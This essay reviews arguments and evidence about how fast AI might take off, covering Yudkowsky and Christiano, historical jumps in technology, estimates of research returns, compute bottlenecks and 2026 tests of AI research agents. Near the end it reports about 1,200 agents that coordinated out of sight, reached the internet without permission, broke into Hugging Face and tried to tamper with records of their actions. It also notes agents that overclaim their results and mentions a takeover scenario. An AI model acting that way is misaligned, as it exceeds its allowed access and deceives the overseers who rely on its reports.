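### A week or a century

Yudkowsky also had an argument for extreme speed that didn't depend on history. People find a takeoff of less than a week startling, he wrote, only because they are used to human timescales, which have no special status in physics. He guessed that a self-improving AI would take off in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them isn't very wide. At two billion operations a second, the takeoff would last less than about six days or more than about 158 years, and in the slower case some faster AI would take off first.

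He rightly called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. It gives every power of ten roughly the same chance, which ignores what is known about how AI is made. AI depends on human industry, at least at the start, so human timescales aren't arbitrary for it. Large training runs take months and chip factories take years to build, and both fall inside the gap that he considered narrow.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

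Ten years after the debate with Hanson, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a testable definition of a "slow" takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. In a slow takeoff, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled over a single year. Christiano expected this to happen because, he argued, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the best one, and a slightly worse version of an extraordinary AI would still transform the world.

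Even what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be very fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is growth of roughly 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year. If the world economy stood at 100 in 2040, 200 in 2044 and 400 in 2045, Christiano would call that a slow takeoff. It would probably count as moderate in Bostrom's classification.

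The word "slow" is also misleading because, for any given arrival date of superintelligence, people who expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense expect more upheaval beforehand. They think weaker systems will already have transformed the economy.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. World output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years before that. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when agriculture began, without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Estimates for such remote periods are very rough. Nothing since 3000 BC qualifies, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. Christiano didn't rule out a takeoff this fast, and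 later gave it a chance of about 30 percent.

Yudkowsky objected that a takeoff might never show up in economic statistics. He thought the most likely future was one in which "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". A superintelligence that intended to take over would have no reason to raise output first. In a report for the charity Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson avoided this problem by defining takeoff in terms of what AI could do. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

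Nobody can judge Christiano's prediction yet, because world output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. The lack of a doubling still matters, because AI systems are already proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the economy looks much as it did before. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first and Christiano would have been wrong, but if it arrives in 2045, he could easily be right.

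### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano's argument relies on technologies improving gradually, but some have improved abruptly. AI Impacts began collecting these exceptions in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to help judge whether AI might improve abruptly too. Grace (2020) reported the results for 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events had clearly brought more progress at once than the earlier trend would have brought in another century. Five more had brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 broke from trends too unclear for the break to seem remarkable.

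The atomic bomb is the most dramatic case of sudden technological progress. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Some of the jumps depend on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was an enormous advance for short messages, but a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But naval ships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve it was only eleven to thirteen years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and shipbuilders took about forty years to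 build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden result. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none of that affected the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly that far.

AI research could have a similar threshold. Suppose a research project takes a hundred steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes fewer than one project in a hundred. At 99 percent it finishes about 37 in a hundred, and at 99.9 percent about 90. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn an AI that needs constant checking into one that can do research alone.

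Grace's ten events don't show that ten in 37 technologies jump, because both early telegraph cables belong to the same trend and many of the cases were suggested by people who already suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It estimates that about four would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, and says even four is probably too many. Large jumps seem uncommon but not extremely rare. Nearly all of them were jumps in one narrow measure. The Paris Gun of the First World War, for example, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it made little difference to the war.

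### From the village idiot to Einstein

A memorable argument for a fast takeoff in the 2010s was a drawing in Bostrom's book of a line with a mouse at one end, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other. Yudkowsky, who came up with the idea, imagined AI moving slowly along the line for years while people dismissed it as stupid, and then crossing the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein in "one month or some similarly short period".

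*What is superintelligence?* (2016), a text for general readers, first considers a scenario in which AI takes fifty years to reach Einstein's level. It then considers a faster one, in which progress matches the distances on the line of intelligence. In that case, people would have one year between a machine as clever as the village idiot and one as clever as Einstein, and six years before superintelligence.

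The drawing is based on Yudkowsky's point that human brains share a design, so they should differ much less from one another than from a mouse's brain. But a small difference in design can still mean a large difference in what a machine has to learn, and machines' record in particular skills is mixed.

Chess programs took thirty years to go from the level of a weak tournament amateur, which Mac Hack reached in 1967, to beating the world champion, which Deep Blue did in 1997. Progress in Go was faster. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone head start, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, on equal terms. A single system can go from amateur to champion level much faster than the field did, as AlphaGo Zero showed, but only after people have spent decades learning how to build it.

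The mathematics test MATH has scores from both ends of the human range. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a set of competition problems for school students. A computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. The best language models then scored about 7. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent in June 2022 and OpenAI's o1 passed 90 in September 2024, so models went from slightly above the PhD student to slightly above the medallist in a little over two years.

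Progress then sped up. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Over the next fourteen months, models' scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from very low to nearly perfect.

Progress in language is harder to measure. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote plausible paragraphs but soon lost coherence, and by the end of 2022 ChatGPT could write a decent school essay. OpenAI reported that the model behind ChatGPT scored around the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated US bar exam, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored around the top tenth. A later analysis put GPT-4 nearer the middle of the candidates who passed, which is still a large improvement from one model to the next.

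These dates are strong evidence against a takeoff of a month. Seven years separate GPT-2 from the models of 2026, and most of the progress between them was public. The models also never fit at one point on the line in Bostrom's drawing, which has no place for a system that can do research mathematics but fails at easier tasks. In August 2025, weeks after the Olympiad, general language models blundered away pieces in a public chess tournament, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, judged the winner to be at the level of a modest amateur. Even GPT-6.2 Astra still often guesses when it doesn't know a fact.

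There is also a reasonable case for the drawing. Bostrom's caption makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. It says that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than getting from there to one much cleverer than any human. AI researchers needed more than sixty years to produce a program that could hold an ordinary conversation, so if machines surpass everyone at everything by 2040, the caption will have been right by a margin of decades. It already looks right in mathematics, where machines went from school problems to new theorems in about five years.

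Forecasts that Christiano and Yudkowsky made in 2021 also give the faster view some support. Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. An AI did reach it, which favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. But both had thought it unlikely, and one result can't settle a dispute about how AI progresses in general.

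The blogger Scott Alexander once illustrated a "hard takeoff" with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, but this was some years after it had become smarter than a cow, and nobody has started building a ring around the sun. AI took less time to go from ordinary to exceptional human ability than most sceptics assumed, but much longer than a month.

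### Training runs and seed AI

How fast AI will advance remains one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists about the technology. *Why They Disagree*, a paper by three management scholars, used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. It compared pairs drawn from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find the premises at the root of each dispute. About 40 percent of these premises were beliefs about cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. One root of their dispute is whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements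 follow from it.

The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and language models did most of the sorting. But if the finding is roughly right, evidence about speed should be able to change minds. However, the evidence so far comes from a different process than the one in dispute.

Yudkowsky's seed AI could have rewritten itself in secret on a modest computer. A modern language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, which neither the model nor its makers can read like a program. To make a substantially better model, a company usually has to collect data, fill a data centre with chips and spend months on training. It then sells the result, partly to pay for the next model. An industry that needs this much money and electricity is hard to hide. Investors notice the spending, customers find the flaws, and rivals study the product.

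These differences largely explain why progress has been visible and no company has left the others far behind. They also limit what we can learn from the record about an intelligence explosion. Human researchers, using ever more computing power, directed nearly all the progress from GPT-2 to the models that won gold in 2025. In Bostrom's terms, that progress came before the crossover, and his argument for an explosion depends mainly on what happens after it. Hanson and Yudkowsky were also arguing about AI that takes over the work of improving AI.

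Automated researchers would still need chips and training runs, which may keep the takeoff gradual. But a company could run thousands of them without hiring anyone, and they might find ways to get far more from the hardware it already owned. Customers and rivals would also learn less if the company kept its best models for its own research. Seven years of public releases therefore can't show how long the same amount of further progress would take. To detect rapid gains early, Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI speeds up AI research inside the leading companies. They suggest that planners who still assume a long timeline should reconsider if AI systems come to automate more than half of that research.

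## Evidence from AI that helps build AI

In 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. Chan and colleagues compiled many of these figures in September. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All 22 wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They argue that this could set off an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

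### Shares of work and speed of progress

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The 26 percent figure is Anthropic's own measurement, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, though the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

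Neither percentage measures how fast the research is progressing. Suppose a team's programmers write 100 lines of code a day, and AI starts adding 400 more, mostly for small tools that nobody would have bothered to make before. AI then writes 80 percent of the code, but the programmers have as much work as before, and the research speeds up only if the extra tools help.

Even when AI does replace human work, it speeds up only the part it replaces. Here is an invented project that takes 20 days without AI:

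| Part of the project | Days without AI | AI writes 80% of the code, ten times as fast | All coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Running experiments | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Choosing what to test and interpreting results | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 14.2 | 12 |
| Speed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

By the same reasoning, if the 26 percent of Anthropic's research that AI completes took no time and nothing else changed, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

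The table can also mislead in the other direction, because it keeps the project fixed. Researchers who can get anything coded in a morning may test five designs instead of one. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also thought a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

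Later in the year METR examined Anthropic from the inside and found that it was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

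Doubling the speed in a year is a large effect, but more staff and more computers could account for part of it. The acceleration premise also requires the gains to compound, so that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, and one doubling can't show that.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that offers a cleaner comparison. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI assistant, so the figure measures how much one model improved on the other. The task also had a clear numerical goal, so participants didn't have to decide what was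 worth researching.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such measurements were getting harder to make even as the abilities being measured rose quickly.

### A year of progress in five weeks

The case for an explosion depends mainly on what would happen once AI did all the research. To gauge the size of that AI workforce, Chan and colleagues first estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives between 2 million and 200 million, whereas the leading companies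 now employ thousands of researchers.

This calculation counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running its models, which would leave none for customers. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

A huge workforce would speed up research, but progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Averaged over the three areas, λ (the effect of adding researchers) is 1.40 and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

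Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the next takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and all nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

This is what would follow if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. Training time is one such bottleneck, because the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, far less than a large training run. Developers would therefore have to find most of their gains without training a new model from scratch, or make training much faster. Ord's work on generation time raises the same difficulty.

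The estimates of r are also shaky. Eth and Davidson, who both co-wrote the September paper, explained the method in 2025. They compared how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew, and concluded that the software probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. For example, if efficiency doubled nine times while cumulative research effort doubled six times, r would be 1.5.

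Nobody has a direct record of research effort, however. The estimates behind the five-week scenario are based on the number of people who published papers in each area, so they depend on how each area is defined. If effort in the example had actually doubled ten times, r would be 0.9 instead of 1.5, and progress would fade instead of accelerating. The estimates are therefore very uncertain, with 90 percent intervals for r of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 in the three areas. Two of these intervals extend well below 1.

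Computing power is a more serious problem, because it grew at the same time as the research workforce. Some of the progress credited to researchers in the estimates may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when trained with a lot of compute but fairly small gains otherwise.

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Growing compute could easily produce such a result. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same r would not change the scenario much, since the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. But if thinking drives only half of progress and experiments drive the other half, Davidson and Houlden's model would cut λ from 1.40 to 0.70. That is below the β of 1.01, so progress would slow down.

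Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones can't, gains in ability would matter more than these estimates assume. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that economists have tested the equations mainly on fields that grow by a few percent a year.

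### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If a company's AI workforce grew a hundredfold while its computers stayed the same, each AI researcher would have a hundredth as much compute for experiments. Research would still speed up if careful thought could make up for the missing experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research however much labour is added.

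The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute makes a large difference. Suppose the two count equally at the start, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek spent on each between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more of it per employee if it can use compute in place of people, but will hardly change the mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

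Two versions of the analysis gave incompatible results from the same 27 observations. The baseline version gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. The other version, based on large experiments, gave −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra AI researchers useless without extra experiments.

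The answers differ because the two versions are based on different assumptions about what researchers need. In the baseline version, they need raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as we would expect if it could replace staff. In the other version, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as we would expect if staff could do little without experiments.

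Neither estimate is reliable. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, and it does. The version with large experiments crudely assumes that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, a ratio Whitfill and Wu took from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This holds the number of large experiments constant for a decade, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

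They also report that both results held up in their checks. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, just below the level an explosion needs. And companies have in the past used computers in place of people, while an explosion would require the reverse, on a far larger scale than anything in the spending data.

If experiments have to grow along with the biggest models, more efficient software wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because it would make the experiments and the models equally more efficient. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size wouldn't remove it either, unless researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think this might happen, since researchers can already draw some conclusions from very small experiments, but say that only more data can settle the question.

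### Tests of research ability

All these calculations begin with AI that can completely replace human researchers. The tests published in 2026 suggest that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, can already do much of the researchers' work when success is easy to measure. They do much worse when they have to decide what counts as success.

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported one of the agents' best results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Several agents worked in parallel on the safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents produced better solutions than human experts. But the comparison with people was limited, and the agents had a fixed target because a program scored their attempts by how well the trained model performed.

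The AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting program took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Without internet access, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models because they chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results better. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and all the techniques behind the winning results resembled ones that researchers had already published.

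*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that was entirely about inventing a method. AI agents had to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best result was only 15 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye answer their title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

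This comparison is demanding because the human technique was a published success, and many human ideas fail. It also covers only one invention. Still, an AI researcher that exaggerates its results creates extra work for whoever checks them, and no calculation of workforce size includes that work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in credits to answer each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then judged the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

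According to the records, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They dismissed promising ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and they finished with more than half their credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

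Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But peer review, the usual alternative, has worse problems. Chan and colleagues mention an AI-written paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues object to this kind of evidence because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When a leading conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

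The agents' weakness at open-ended research may matter less for AI than it would for history or biology, because much of AI progress consists of improving efficiency, speed and test scores, which are easy to measure. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw network into a useful assistant. Even if agents only refined existing methods, large numbers of them could make each generation of models considerably cheaper. No one knows whether such refinements can continue without new ideas from people.

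Good results on measurable tasks don't always carry over to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What AI researchers disagree about

Well before these tests, researchers disagreed about the distinction between having ideas and carrying them out. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and executing them, and both optimists and sceptics often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought telling good ideas from bad ones was harder than producing them.

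Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively. The others disagreed mostly about how direct the path was. Researchers at the leading companies tended to expect steady improvements to be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

Each side offered explanations for the other's opinion, which may all be true but don't show who is right about the technology. People at the companies said they had watched one confident objection after another prove false. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress.

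The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many people accept them. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 agreed to take part. Some of the 25 were found through earlier participants and a training programme for AI safety research. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but because of how the group was formed, this doesn't mean that 80 percent of the field thinks so.

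Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for themselves or governments. A start-up founder disagreed, because companies that need to raise billions of dollars a year have to show investors that revenue is growing. If the majority is right, the public may learn late about an acceleration.

More openness might not end the disagreement. CSET held an expert workshop in July 2025 and found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. It concluded that new data might not settle the question, because participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks coding and running experiments hold research back can see Anthropic's 26 percent as a quarter of the way to full automation, while someone who thinks good ideas are the limit can accept the same figure and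 conclude that researchers have better tools.

### Sixty years without validation

El Louadi reached the most sweeping negative conclusion about the evidence in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which appeared just before most of these studies. El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. Experiments on self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had invented every major advance of the period, including models that process images as well as text and models that spend longer reasoning about hard questions.

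His main claim, that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement without human help, still holds. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without people, hadn't been achieved. The tests by Epoch AI and Prime Intellect also fit his observation that new methods come from people.

Evidence from the past year fits less well with El Louadi's claim, quoted from another review, that people control everything that matters in AI development "at every stage". Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about its research direction, although they still supply the major new ideas. El Louadi also wrote that AI had shown no autonomous agency, which is hard to reconcile with an incident in the summer of 2026, although that incident didn't involve self-improvement. About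 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board. According to Chan and colleagues, they got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

El Louadi's statistical evidence was weak from the start. His chart shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration up to 2025, but he calculated the line by applying a known formula to the growth in training compute. It would look smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development, because it leaves out improvements in software. Measured results look less steady. METR's estimates of the length of the longest tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024, though more compute and better human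 ideas could also explain the change.

He also argued that returns were diminishing, because spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025 while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains on any test must shrink as scores approach that limit.

The sixty years since Good made his argument are weak evidence about acceleration. He claimed that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an intelligence explosion, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do any useful AI research. The long wait is evidence against forecasts, including Good's, that such a machine would arrive sooner, but it can't show what the machine would do.

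Better models alone wouldn't confirm Good's claim either. Liu, Feng and colleagues point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) that an AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. For example, a company might use the same human-designed training method to make ten successive models, each better at programming than the last, without any of them improving the method. To test Good's claim, researchers would have to give successive models the same people, chips and time, and measure how much each contributed to building the next. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 did something similar for a single script.
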